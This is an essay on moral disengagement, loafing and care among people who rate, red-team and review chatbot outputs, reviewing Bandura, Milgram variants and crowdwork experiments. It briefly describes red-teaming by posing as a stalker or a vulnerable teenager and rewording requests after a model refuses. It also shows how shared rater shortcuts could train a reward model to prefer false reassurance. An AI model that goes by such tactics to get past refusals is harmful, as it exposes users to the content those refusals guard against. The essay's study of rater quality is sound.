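# Moral disengagement among the people who rate and review AI outputs

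## Raters, reviewers and the theory of moral disengagement

AI companies rely on people to judge what their models produce. Some compare chatbot answers and pick the better one. Others try to trick a model into misbehaving, or read conversations that a filter has flagged and decide what to do about them. Their judgements influence how a chatbot talks, what it refuses, and which users a company warns, bans or reports to the police.

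Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people act against their own moral standards without blaming themselves. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he applied the idea to massacres, executions and the arms trade. Later researchers used it to study schools, offices and online quarrels. Someone might reasonably suspect it among people who rate and review AI outputs, because they work far from anyone their decisions affect, handle a great many items, are unknown to outsiders, and share responsibility for the result with many others.

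Tired, underpaid or badly instructed people also do careless work, so carelessness alone is weak evidence of moral disengagement. Researchers have hardly ever measured moral disengagement in raters or reviewers. Most of the theory's support comes from people in other situations, some of them very different from rating AI outputs.

### The three jobs

A rater is paid to label data or to score and compare AI outputs. Companies also call raters annotators, labellers or AI trainers. A rater might mark whether a photograph contains a bicycle, score an answer for accuracy from one to five, or choose between two replies to the same question. Companies check the work by mixing in gold questions, items whose answers they already know.

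A red-teamer tries to make a model behave badly so that its developers can find and fix the fault. That may mean posing as a stalker who wants an address, or as a teenager who wants to hide an eating disorder, and rewording the request when the model refuses.

A content reviewer decides whether a post, a conversation or an AI output breaks a rule or needs action. On social media, reviewers are usually called content moderators. At a chatbot company, a reviewer may see a conversation because an automatic filter flagged a threat of violence, and must decide whether to close the case, escalate it or suspend the account.

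In all three jobs, care means the attention and effort a person gives to judging correctly. Researchers can measure it by the errors people catch, their accuracy, the time they spend or the problems they report.

### From one click to a chatbot's answer

In a preference comparison, a rater picks one of two answers to the same question. In a hypothetical example, a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" Answer A is short and warns that the combination can harm the kidneys, so the user should ask a pharmacist. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and it says there is nothing to worry about. The rater is in a hurry and clicks on B because it is more pleasant to read.

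The company stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, and pools the record with a great many others. It then trains a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, the prediction is that 50% of raters would choose A. If A scores one point higher, the prediction rises to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

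Next, the chatbot writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Months later, somebody asks about a different medicine and gets an answer that no rater has seen.

On its own, the hurried click did almost no harm. Suppose that 80% of careful raters would choose A in comparisons of this sort, and that one rater in five starts clicking at random. A's share falls to 74%, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.05. Random clicking weakens the preference that the reward model learns, but doesn't reverse it.

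Shortcuts do more damage when raters share them. If the hurried raters all choose B, the longer, friendlier answer, A's share falls to 64%. If more than three in eight raters do this, B wins the majority and the reward model learns that people prefer false reassurance.

A rater who thinks "my click makes no difference" is nearly right, but the same habit across the whole workforce may make a considerable difference. Because the rater's belief is mostly true, it is hard to accuse them of self-deception.

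The three jobs also put workers at very different distances from the people their work affects. A content reviewer's decision can affect a particular person the same day. A red-teamer sees the harmful output, but produces it deliberately in a test so that real users won't get it. A rater who compares answers is furthest away, because their choices affect no identifiable person, only the answers that everyone who later uses the chatbot is likely to get.

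### Bandura's eight mechanisms

In Bandura's account, people adopt moral standards as they grow up and refrain from violating them because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. This self-control works only when something activates it, and people can switch it off at four points: how they see the conduct, their own part in it, its consequences, and the people it hurts. Bandura lists eight mechanisms for doing this across the four points. The examples in the table are invented.

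| Mechanism | What the person does | Illustration from rating or review work |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the conduct as serving a worthy purpose | "The sooner we finish, the sooner patients get this chatbot, so skimming is fine." |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the conduct a harmless name | A reviewer closes forty reports unread and calls it "clearing the queue". |
| Advantageous comparison | Sets the conduct beside something worse | "At least I open both answers. Some people just click." |
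| Displacement of responsibility | Treats an authority as the one who is answerable | "The guidelines say to score tone, so the wrong dose is their problem." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Feels less answerable because others share the task | "Four other people are rating this one." |
| Distortion of consequences | Ignores, minimises or disbelieves the harm | "It's only training data." |
| Dehumanisation | Stops seeing the people affected as people | A reviewer thinks of a suicidal user as ticket 4471. |
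| Attribution of blame | Holds the victim or the circumstances responsible | "Anyone who asks a chatbot about overdoses has himself to blame." |

Bandura wrote about displacing responsibility onto people in authority. Raters may also displace it onto a written rule or a machine, as with the guidelines in the table. This extends the theory and needs its own evidence.

Several of Bandura's remarks on organisations fit rating work closely. He argues that when a firm divides a job into small routine parts, people shift their attention from the morality of the whole to the details and efficiency of their own part. Disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor face the person it hurts. It also tends to develop gradually. One of his examples is a prison guard whose task in 126 executions was to strap the condemned person's legs to the chair. At first the guard thought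 about it at home afterwards, but eventually, he said, "it was just another job."

Bandura says the most effective functionaries work hard and feel a strong duty to their superiors, but feel no accountability for the effects of their actions. By that logic, a morally disengaged rater need not be careless. A rater could pass every gold question and meet every time target without ever wondering how the chatbot will affect its users. The theory predicts that raters' care will narrow towards whatever the employer checks, but it does not straightforwardly predict less care overall.

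The eight mechanisms don't always predict the same behaviour. For *Moral Disengagement Mechanisms Predict Cyber Aggression Among Emerging Adults*, Nocera, Dahlen and colleagues (2022) gave questionnaires to 404 people aged 18 to 29 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Different mechanisms predicted different kinds of online aggression, and only dehumanisation predicted all four kinds studied. The respondents did online piecework, but the questionnaires covered how they treat others online, not how carefully they work.

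Evidence from inside AI development is thinner still. In *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Mensch and Ochasi argue that using AI can trigger several of Bandura's mechanisms, including moral justification and the shifting of responsibility. They offer no new data but draw on a 2023 interview study by Nichol and colleagues, in which many developers of medical machine learning morally distanced their own work from any harm it might do. Raters have far less say over a product than developers do, so it would not be surprising if they did the same. However, the interviews cover how developers describe their responsibility, not whether seeing it as small leads them to do worse work.

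### Shared responsibility and degrading labels: the 1975 experiment

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson ran the experiment that comes closest to founding the theory. Participants acted as supervisors over a group of people solving problems, and could punish poor performance with electric shocks at any intensity they chose. The supervisors didn't know that the shocks never reached anyone.

The experimenters varied whether supervisors set the punishment personally or jointly as a group, and whether the problem solvers were described to them in humane, animal or neutral terms. This made six combinations, and each supervisor had ten occasions to punish. The experimenters also varied whether punishment reliably improved the problem solvers' performance or usually failed to.

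Supervisors punished more harshly when the group shared responsibility and when the people being punished were described in degrading terms. Punishment rose greatly when both conditions were present. When punishment didn't work, supervisors escalated it sharply against people the experimenters had described as animals, as if the failure proved that they deserved it. Supervisors were unwilling to punish people described in humanising terms harshly, even when harsh punishment worked.

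The experimenters also recorded how the supervisors talked about punishment, which bears most on the theory. Supervisors who decided alone about people described as human rarely made excuses and uniformly rejected punitive measures, while those who decided jointly about people described in degrading terms often justified them. Supervisors who excused themselves punished more harshly than those who disapproved. Bandura's 1999 article plots the level of punishment under each condition without giving sample sizes, so its charts show the direction and rough size of each effect but not how much of it could be due to chance.

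The experiment applies only partly to raters. It shows that sharing a decision can loosen people's restraint, and that excuses and harshness go together. But the supervisors were choosing to hurt someone, whereas a rater who skims has stopped trying, and the experiment did not measure effort. Research on social loafing (doing less in a shared task than one would alone) has found that working in a group can lower effort even when no moral question is involved. If raters who share items take less care, the cause could be either moral disengagement or social loafing.

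### Milgram's distances

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run in 1961 and 1962, are the usual evidence that distance from a victim makes it easier to harm them. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and increasing by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many participants continued to 450 volts.

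*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pools the results of 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total. Four of the versions, with 40 participants each, varied how close the learner was to the participant. When the learner sat in another room and did not cry out, 26 participants gave every shock. When he cried out from the other room, 25 did. The number fell to 16 when the learner was in the same room, and to 12 when participants had to hold his hand to the shock plate.

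The drop from 65% to 30% is large but uneven. Being in the room with the stranger made a difference, while hearing his protests through a wall made almost none. Telling raters about the users at the other end may therefore do little to make them more careful.

Two less famous versions are more useful for thinking about raters. In one, the participant only read out the test words while somebody else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. This is close to a rater's position, because a rater also does a necessary step in a process that someone else completes. In the other, the learner was as far away as in the ordinary experiment, but the experimenter let the participant choose the shock level, and one person in 40 went to 450 volts.

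Distance weakened people's resistance to someone who was pushing them, but it did not make them cruel, since almost nobody went to the maximum without the push. For raters, the push would be a time target, a pay rate or an instruction, and each could lower care even in a conscientious person. Distance from the authority also matters, and a rater at home is far from the boss as well as the user. When the experimenter left the room, full obedience dropped to 9 of 40 in one version and 15 of 40 in another.

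These numbers may be unreliable, because Milgram designed his versions of the experiment ad hoc and most had 40 participants or fewer. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often departed from the script and that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up. If some of them didn't believe the shocks were real, the obedience rates partly reflect that disbelief.

A later experiment is closer to the conditions of screen work. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) put participants in front of a computer-generated learner. According to the review *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience*, 23 people could see and hear the learner throughout, and six of them withdrew before the end. Another 11 lost sight of the learner early on and then communicated only by text, and all 11 gave every shock. The result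 is suggestive because most chatbot raters see text, but with groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Do people harm because they stop caring, or because they believe?

Milgram argued that participants entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and no longer felt fully responsible. Bandura's displacement of responsibility is a closely related idea. Haslam and Reicher (2012) reject Milgram's explanation in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. They argue that people do harm because they identify with a cause and with the authority who speaks for it, a view they call engaged followership. (This is Alexander Haslam, not Nick Haslam, who wrote *Meta-Milgram*.)

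Part of their evidence is how hesitant participants responded to the experimenter's prompts. They tended to continue when told that the experiment required it but to refuse when told that they had no choice, which is odd if they were simply obeying orders. Participants also wrote to Milgram afterwards describing their participation as a service to science, and one was "happy to have been of service". The more a version of the experiment led people to identify with the experimenter, the more of them went to the maximum shock.

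Applied to rating work, this suggests that the concern would be a rater who believes in the company's mission and follows a bad guideline with energy and skill, rather than a careless one.

The two theories are more alike than the dispute suggests. Bandura considers moral justification, together with euphemism and flattering comparison, the most powerful group of mechanisms because it replaces self-blame with pride. Moral justification has worked on anyone who believes in the cause. The theories disagree about responsibility, since Bandura expects people to push it away, while Haslam and Reicher expect followers to claim it, provided that the authority approves.

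In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) argue that the case for engaged followership is weak. Milgram's participants showed great stress and needed repeated prompting, which is not how enthusiasts behave. Those who said afterwards that they had been serving science may have been trying to save face. For one of the versions of the experiment that produced the most obedience, experts judged that participants would identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A recent experiment that presented the task as a commercial marketing test got as much obedience as one that presented it as science. This last finding matters for raters because most of them work for businesses and may feel no great loyalty to them.

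On the other side, *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports four online studies in which 61% of participants completed the harmful task, and concludes that willingness to follow depends at least partly on the cause people think they are advancing. "Partly" seems about right, since nothing in this exchange rules out that some people follow because they believe in the cause and others because they feel the decision isn't theirs.

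Milgram asked participants who was responsible, and their answers fit poorly with the theory of the agentic state. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had refused mostly held themselves responsible, while those who had gone all the way put only slightly more responsibility on the experimenter than on themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants answered afterwards, once they had had time to reflect, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks. That is a fair reply, but it means that the theory's key psychological claim was not measured while participants were deciding whether to obey.

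### What studies of ordinary workplaces add

Rating is a job, so evidence from other jobs should be a better guide than experiments with shock machines. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled existing research on moral disengagement in the workplace. Workers who scored higher on moral disengagement committed more misconduct, did less to help beyond their duties, thought more about quitting and performed their core tasks less well.

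Moral disengagement was linked to misconduct through the steps Bandura had proposed. Disengaged workers noticed moral issues less, judged them less strictly and expected to feel less guilt. After the misconduct, however, they felt more guilt and shame, so disengagement does not suppress these feelings permanently. Ogunfowora and colleagues also found that abusive supervision and office politics were strongly associated with disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment protected against it only weakly. If that holds for raters, how a contractor treats them may affect their disengagement more than any code of ethics it gives them.

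Care is closer to task performance than to misconduct such as theft and lying, and the evidence linking moral disengagement to task performance is slight. In *The role of propensity to moral disengagement*, Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues (2025) surveyed 405 employees in a wide range of occupations. Those more prone to disengage rated their own task performance lower, with a correlation of -0.16. Conscientiousness, a personality trait, correlated with performance at 0.42. Squaring these correlations suggests that moral disengagement could account for roughly 3% or less of the differences in performance between workers, and conscientiousness for about 18%.

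The survey also measured a trait, a person's general inclination to disengage. The worry about rating work is that the job itself puts people into a disengaged state, whatever their general inclination. A one-off survey of self-ratings can't show whether the job has that effect.

### Four things that look like moral disengagement

Carelessness has several other possible causes, and each leaves different traces.

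Tired raters make more errors late in a shift and recover after a rest, regardless of who is responsible for the outcome. Bandura's gradual disengagement, by contrast, should build over weeks of repetition, and a night's sleep shouldn't reverse it.

Rational saving of effort depends on incentives. If a rater earns the same for a careful answer as for a quick one and nobody checks, the rater earns more by working quickly. Such a rater may feel fully responsible for the result but have decided that the wage doesn't cover more effort. Care should rise with higher pay or more gold questions, whose known answers are used to check raters' work.

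A rater may not know enough about ibuprofen to see that answer B is dangerous, in which case extra effort won't help much. A rater may also not know what the ratings are for. This second kind of ignorance is a problem for the theory, because moral disengagement requires a standard to disengage from, and someone who doesn't know that a click could affect anybody has no reason to apply a moral standard to it.

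Protective detachment is the emotional distance that lets a person go on doing distressing work. It can look like dehumanisation, and researchers have described a defensive form of dehumanisation that serves this purpose. But detachment alone is not evidence that a reviewer is careless, because someone who feels little while reading about child abuse may classify it very accurately, perhaps more accurately than someone who is in tears.

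These causes also interact. A tired, badly paid rater has more reason to make excuses, so "it's only training data" may be a result of the carelessness rather than its cause.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether raters have become less careful has to be judged by what they do, including the errors they miss, their accuracy on items with known answers, the time they spend and the problems they report. Raters who say that they feel detached, or that the work is meaningless, are telling us something important about the job, but this doesn't show that their ratings got worse. The employer's choice of measures also matters, because gold questions could miss the narrowing that Bandura's theory predicts. A rater can pass them all and still ignore a danger that no guideline mentions.

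A fall in raters' care is evidence of moral disengagement only if their sense of responsibility also changed. The best evidence of that change would come from measuring their sense of responsibility while they work, under conditions that differ in how responsibility is shared. Research on anonymity and bystanders gives reasons to expect a change, but researchers would still need to ask the raters.

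Whether restoring raters' sense of responsibility also restores their care is the most telling question and the hardest to test cleanly. If a company puts each rater's name on their ratings and accuracy improves, the raters may feel more responsible. They may also fear being caught, in which case they are still rationally saving effort, but under new incentives. A cleaner test would keep pay and checking the same and change only what raters know or feel about their part in the result.

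Grzyb and Dolinski tried something of this kind in a milder version of Milgram's experiment, with ten switches and a maximum of 150 volts. Forty participants only tested the learner and punished his mistakes, while another 40 first taught him the material, so that his mistakes would be partly their own failure. Refusals rose from 4 in the first group to 9 in the second, a difference too small to rule out chance. Participants who had taught the learner also needed more prompting to go on, a statistically significant difference. But teaching someone creates a bond as well as a responsibility, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two made people hesitate.

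## Labellers told that their work would be thrown away

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) reports an experiment on Mechanical Turk that gave every worker the same labelling task at the same pay and varied only what they knew about the purpose of their labels. The researchers used an alias to hire 2,471 people, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, who thought it was an ordinary job.

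Workers first had to watch an unpaid three-minute video and pass a quiz. They then had to click on the centre of every cell in a series of medical images. Each image held 90 cells and took about five minutes. The first paid 10 cents, the second 9 cents, and so on down to 2 cents for the ninth and each one after it. Workers could stop after any image.

The purpose group watched a video that thanked them and explained that researchers had more images than they could label and needed help finding tumour cells. The no-explanation group heard the same instructions without the thanks, and with "objects of interest" in place of tumour cells. The discard group watched the same video as the no-explanation group, but also read that the system would not record their labels, and had to confirm in the quiz that they understood this. After each image they read again that none of their points would be saved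 and that they would still get paid.

| | Purpose group | No-explanation group | Discard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within five pixels of the centre | 93.0% | 90.4% | 88.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |
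| Workers' rating of how meaningful the task was (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.54 | 3.44 |

Telling workers the purpose of the task led more of them to take part and to work for longer. The share who labelled five or more images was nearly a quarter higher than in the group given no explanation. Slightly fewer workers took part when told their labels would be discarded than when given no explanation, but the difference just missed statistical significance. These two groups did not differ reliably in how much they labelled.

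Chandler and Kapelner interpret the hourly earnings as evidence that people accept less money for meaningful work. But the differences from the middle group weren't statistically significant, and the pay scale may have produced some of them. Each image paid less than the one before, so a group that labels more images will earn less per hour even if everyone works at the same speed.

Accuracy showed the opposite pattern to quantity. On the strict two-pixel measure, the discard group scored 7.2 percentage points below the no-explanation group, while the purpose group scored only 0.7 points above it, which could easily be chance. The 7.2-point gap gives every image equal weight. The gap is less than 4 points in the table's averages, which weight workers equally, so the discard group's accuracy probably fell most among people who labelled many images.

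### Why discarding the labels lowered accuracy but not quantity

Workers in the discard group earned the same for labelling an image carelessly as for labelling it carefully, so they had as much reason as anyone to label another. They had much less reason to zoom in and find the exact centre of a cell.

Workers in the other two groups presumably believed that accuracy mattered to someone. Everyone had been told that it was very important to click close to the centre, and at least one worker in the no-explanation group guessed that the objects were cells. Learning about the cancer research gave people a reason to label another image for 2 cents, but they already had a reason to click carefully.

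Chandler and Kapelner suggest a simpler explanation, that accuracy dropped because workers who know nobody will check their labels have no incentive to be careful. This is the rational saving of effort described earlier as an alternative explanation to moral disengagement. The workers' ratings fit it fairly well, since the discard group did not rate the task as significantly less meaningful, purposeful or enjoyable than the no-explanation group did. But only people who finished the job gave these ratings, and those most put off by the warning had probably left.

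The workers' comments faintly suggest a moral difference between the groups. One man in the purpose group apologised that his mouse was too sensitive for accurate clicking, and Chandler and Kapelner found no such apologies from the discard group. This evidence is anecdotal, since only about a quarter of workers left any comment.

Workers in the discard group remained careful even though they had read several times that their labels would be thrown away. They placed 88% of the cells within five pixels. Chandler and Kapelner barred anyone who found fewer than a fifth of the cells on three images, but this was rare and happened about equally often in each group. Some workers may have doubted the warning or worried about their standing on the site, but many seem to have done the job properly out of habit or pride.

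Labelling many images was associated with a bigger fall in accuracy than being told the work would be discarded. Beyond ten images, accuracy was 14 points lower. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who labelled that many were working too fast or too carelessly from the start. Fatigue could also explain the fall, as could the pay, which by then was a fifth of the starting rate.

### The students and the shredder

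The idea of discarding the work came from a laboratory experiment. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 104 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find ten pairs of adjacent s's on a sheet of random letters. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each further sheet paid 5 cents less than the one before.

One group of students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked each sheet over and filed it. These students completed an average of 9.03 sheets. A second group wrote no names, and the experimenter put their sheets on a pile without looking at them. They averaged 6.77. The experimenter fed a third group's sheets straight into a shredder, and that group averaged 6.34. The difference between the first and second groups was highly significant, but the difference between the second and third was not.

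Ignoring the students' work discouraged them about as much as destroying it. That should worry companies whose raters submit thousands of judgements and never hear what became of them. However, the first group's sheets differed from the second group's in three ways, because they carried a name, were glanced at and went into a folder. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from losing anonymity and how much from a little recognition.

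Ariely and colleagues also looked for cheating. Being ignored made students in the second group stop sooner, but none of them handed in unfinished sheets, though they could have. Whether the third group cheated is unknown because the experimenters shredded its sheets. Chandler and Kapelner filled that gap by measuring accuracy, though with different people and a different task.

A second experiment used a milder way of making the work seem pointless. Forty male Harvard undergraduates built identical Lego figures for a fee that fell with each one. Participants whose finished figures stayed on the desk built an average of 10.6, while those who watched the experimenter take each figure apart as they built the next averaged 7.2.

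All these experiments measured effort on the pointless task itself. Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins (2017), in *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared*, measured it on the next task. They used a real cancelled project, so they didn't have to deceive anyone. The workers had finished taking an inventory of an archive. A week later, the researchers invited them to fill in an online survey for a fixed fee, according to *Meaningless Work Threatens Employees’ Job Performance*, a summary from the German economics institute IWH. Before the survey, some workers learned that the archive had been dissolved after they finished the inventory, and effort fell strongly among them. Nobody had said that the survey answers would go to waste, so the lack of checking is a less convincing explanation here, and disappointment with the first task seems to have carried over to the second.

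### Pointless work is different from harmful work

Nobody in the discard group could hurt anyone by clicking carelessly, because no one was going to use the labels. It's hard to say which moral standard a sloppy click would break, so the workers had little to disengage from. They were right that their accuracy didn't matter, so the drop in accuracy is evidence that people take less care when their work serves no purpose, not that they excuse themselves from responsibility for harm.

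Unlike the workers who were told their work would be discarded, a rater who says "it's only training data" is producing data that the company does use. The belief might still reduce care, much as the discard warning did. But Chandler and Kapelner's experiment had no condition in which workers could ignore a harm, so it can't show whether people use such a belief as an excuse.

Comparing the purpose group with the no-explanation group is more useful for studying distance. Raters who don't know whose model they are training are roughly in the position of the no-explanation group, which was about as accurate as the group who believed they were helping cancer researchers. The estimated benefit of knowing the purpose was 0.7 points, give or take about 3. If care depended mainly on picturing the people who might suffer from a mistake, mentioning cancer should have raised accuracy more. American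 workers showed a borderline gain of 3.9 points, and Indian workers showed none.

This result may not carry over to rating chatbot answers. Chandler and Kapelner deliberately chose cells that were easy to recognise, so accuracy depended mostly on using the mouse patiently. Deciding whether a reassuring answer about medicines is dangerous takes judgement, and a rater who is thinking of a patient might look for problems that another rater would not consider. The video also did not describe what could happen to a patient if a worker missed a cell.

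### When the employer advertises its good deeds

Some employers give workers a moral message about the company instead of explaining the task. Researchers disagree about whether such messages reduce or encourage shirking.

List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that telling workers about a firm's charitable donations encouraged cheating. They hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the advance without finishing the job, or by reporting readable images as unreadable. The number of cheats was 20% higher among workers who had read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. The version published in 2021 covers more than 1,500 workers and puts the increase at 24%.

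List and Momeni's explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves a lapse afterwards. As in moral disengagement, the person escapes self-blame, but they do so by feeling they have earned some credit, and need not pretend that the lapse is harmless. *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, an article in Chicago Booth's magazine, reports that cheating rose by 30% when the firm presented the donation as made on the workers' behalf. That fits the licensing account, since those workers could take some of the credit for the donation.

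A second experiment in the series is less convincing. List and Momeni redirected part of the wage to charity, and cheating rose by 25% when they redirected 5% of it and by 53% when they redirected 29%. The workers may have cheated more because they resented the pay cut.

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, reached the opposite conclusion. In May 2019 they hired 3,907 Mechanical Turk workers for $1.50 each, in the name of a real start-up, to paste information into the contact forms of five interior designers' websites. An ordinary employer could not have checked whether the workers did this, but Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all five websites and could identify each worker's submissions by a unique number in the text.

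Workers could also telephone the designers for a bonus of 10 cents for a voicemail or 25 cents for a completed market survey. The researchers made sure that nobody answered, so every completed survey was fabricated. One worker gave "Microsoft" as the software the designer used.

Some workers had read that the company valued honesty and fairness, others that it gave 5% of its profits to community and environmental causes, and others nothing about values. Half of each group also learned that the company would review 5% of jobs at random. The table shows the raw results.

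| What workers read | Skipped at least one website | Claimed a false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethical values | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| Charitable giving | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Random review | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Ethical values and random review | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Charitable giving and random review | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Burbano and Chiles conclude that both kinds of values message reduce misconduct, but the evidence for shirking is weaker than this suggests. The raw differences between workers who read only a values message and those who read nothing extra could be due to chance. They become significant after statistical adjustments, which put the reduction at 3 to 7 points. One adjustment is for how long each worker spent on the job, but skipping websites shortens the job, so this partly controls for shirking itself. The largest estimates also leave out the workers who spent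 the least time on the page with the message.

The warning about random review had a clearer effect on false bonus claims, and once it was in place, the values messages added very little. A company that already checks its raters with gold questions may therefore gain little from telling them about its values. The warning also reduced the share of workers who thought the employer trusted them, from 78.1% to 72.3%.

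Burbano and Chiles argue that their results are compatible with List and Momeni's. They point out that List and Momeni's main effect was significant only when the donation was "on behalf of all workers", while their own messages credited the company. They also found that workers who reported more volunteering and donating were 3 points more likely to shirk and 4 points more likely to claim a false bonus. This could be moral licensing, but they acknowledge that people who cheat may also exaggerate their generosity. The two studies may also disagree because these messages have small effects in either direction, which modest changes in wording or analysis can reverse.

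Most of the misconduct in Burbano and Chiles's experiment came from a minority. Four workers in five completed the task, although they had good reason to think nobody could check it. About one in ten skipped all five websites, and more than half of those also claimed false bonuses, compared with 2% of workers who skipped none. The messages had a noticeable effect only on the third of workers whose characteristics, such as a lower approval rating on the site, made misconduct most likely. The misconduct seems to reflect differences between workers more than distance weakening everyone's conscience.

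Workers may also judge the employer's motives. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) argues that charity backfires when workers see it as a way to get more out of them. Chicago Booth's account of the experiment says that about 3,000 temporary workers wrote slogans for a pharmaceutical distributor, and that 61% completed a second set when the company offered no donation, compared with 52% when it did. By contrast, *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2021) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers feel closer to their employer and more willing to do extra work, especially if they had felt distant before.

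In the experiment closest to AI training, Hedblom, Hickman and List hired 170 part-time workers in 12 American cities to count things like potholes and broken windows in street photographs. Some had applied after reading that the work would benefit underprivileged children. These workers got through images faster and worked longer hours than the others, and the men among them were also more accurate. But mentioning the children had attracted 26% more interest in the job, so it may have recruited more conscientious people instead of making the same people more careful. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent experiment on chatbot raters, varying only what they know about how the company uses their comparisons.

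## Checking work that a colleague or a machine has already done

Some of Chandler and Kapelner's workers knew that nobody would use their labels. More often, the company will use what raters and reviewers produce, but a colleague or a machine has already done the same work. For example, a rater may have to confirm labels that a model has suggested, or a content reviewer may receive a conversation that a filter and a colleague have both assessed.

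Two checks should catch far more errors than one if the second checker looks as hard as they would alone. The best-known reason to doubt that they will is social loafing, people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

### When people loaf

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023) summarises the conditions that encourage loafing, drawing on a 1993 review by Karau and Williams. People loaf most when nobody can identify or evaluate their effort. They also loaf more when they see little value in the task, when their partner performs well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's.

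Checking finished work can easily meet all of these conditions. If the first checker is good, the second will usually find nothing, and it is then hard for anyone else to tell whether the second checker looked at all.

Loafing resembles Bandura's diffusion of responsibility but can occur without it. A rater may feel fully responsible for a batch of labels and still put less effort into checking them, because a careful second look changes little when the labels are already good.

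Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied what happens when two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. Cymek and colleagues report that the second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. The gradual decline suggests that people learned how little their checking added.

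In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some pairs understood that only the team's performance would count, while others expected individual feedback. People in pairs without individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person.

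A second checker can add little if both people search less carefully than they would alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one person working alone finds 80% of failures. Two people who each searched that well, independently, would both miss a failure only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If each found a quarter fewer failures (60%), both would miss one 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which is hardly better than the 20% that one careful person misses.

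People in pairs who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and having a second checker then helped. The poorer monitoring in other pairs seems to have come from people's belief that nobody would see their individual work.

### The robot and the circuit boards

The experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* replaced the human partner with a machine. Participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, in four blocks of 80. Each image was blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they took. The work lasted about 90 minutes. Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42.

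One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The researchers told this group to find anything the robot had missed and remove any mark it had made by mistake. The robot had only simulated the inspection, and the researchers had placed the marks. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks but only 19 of 24 in the last, which left five for the participant to find.

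Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students who worked alone and saw no marks found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029, but their test statistic gives a value that low only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but with 42 people the result is only suggestive.

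The robot's partners did not search less than the other group, although Cymek and colleagues had expected them to. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. The statistical comparisons of time and area cover only the first three blocks, before the robot had missed anything, but average search times were also about the same in the fourth.

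The researchers suggest that the robot's partners kept moving the square across the board but paid less attention to what it revealed. Similarly, pilots in other research scanned a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure attention in the circuit-board experiment. They inferred the drop in attention from the missed defects.

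If they are right, companies that monitor raters by the time they spend on each item could miss the problem. A rater may open every answer, scroll to the end, spend the usual time on it and still not take in a dangerous sentence.

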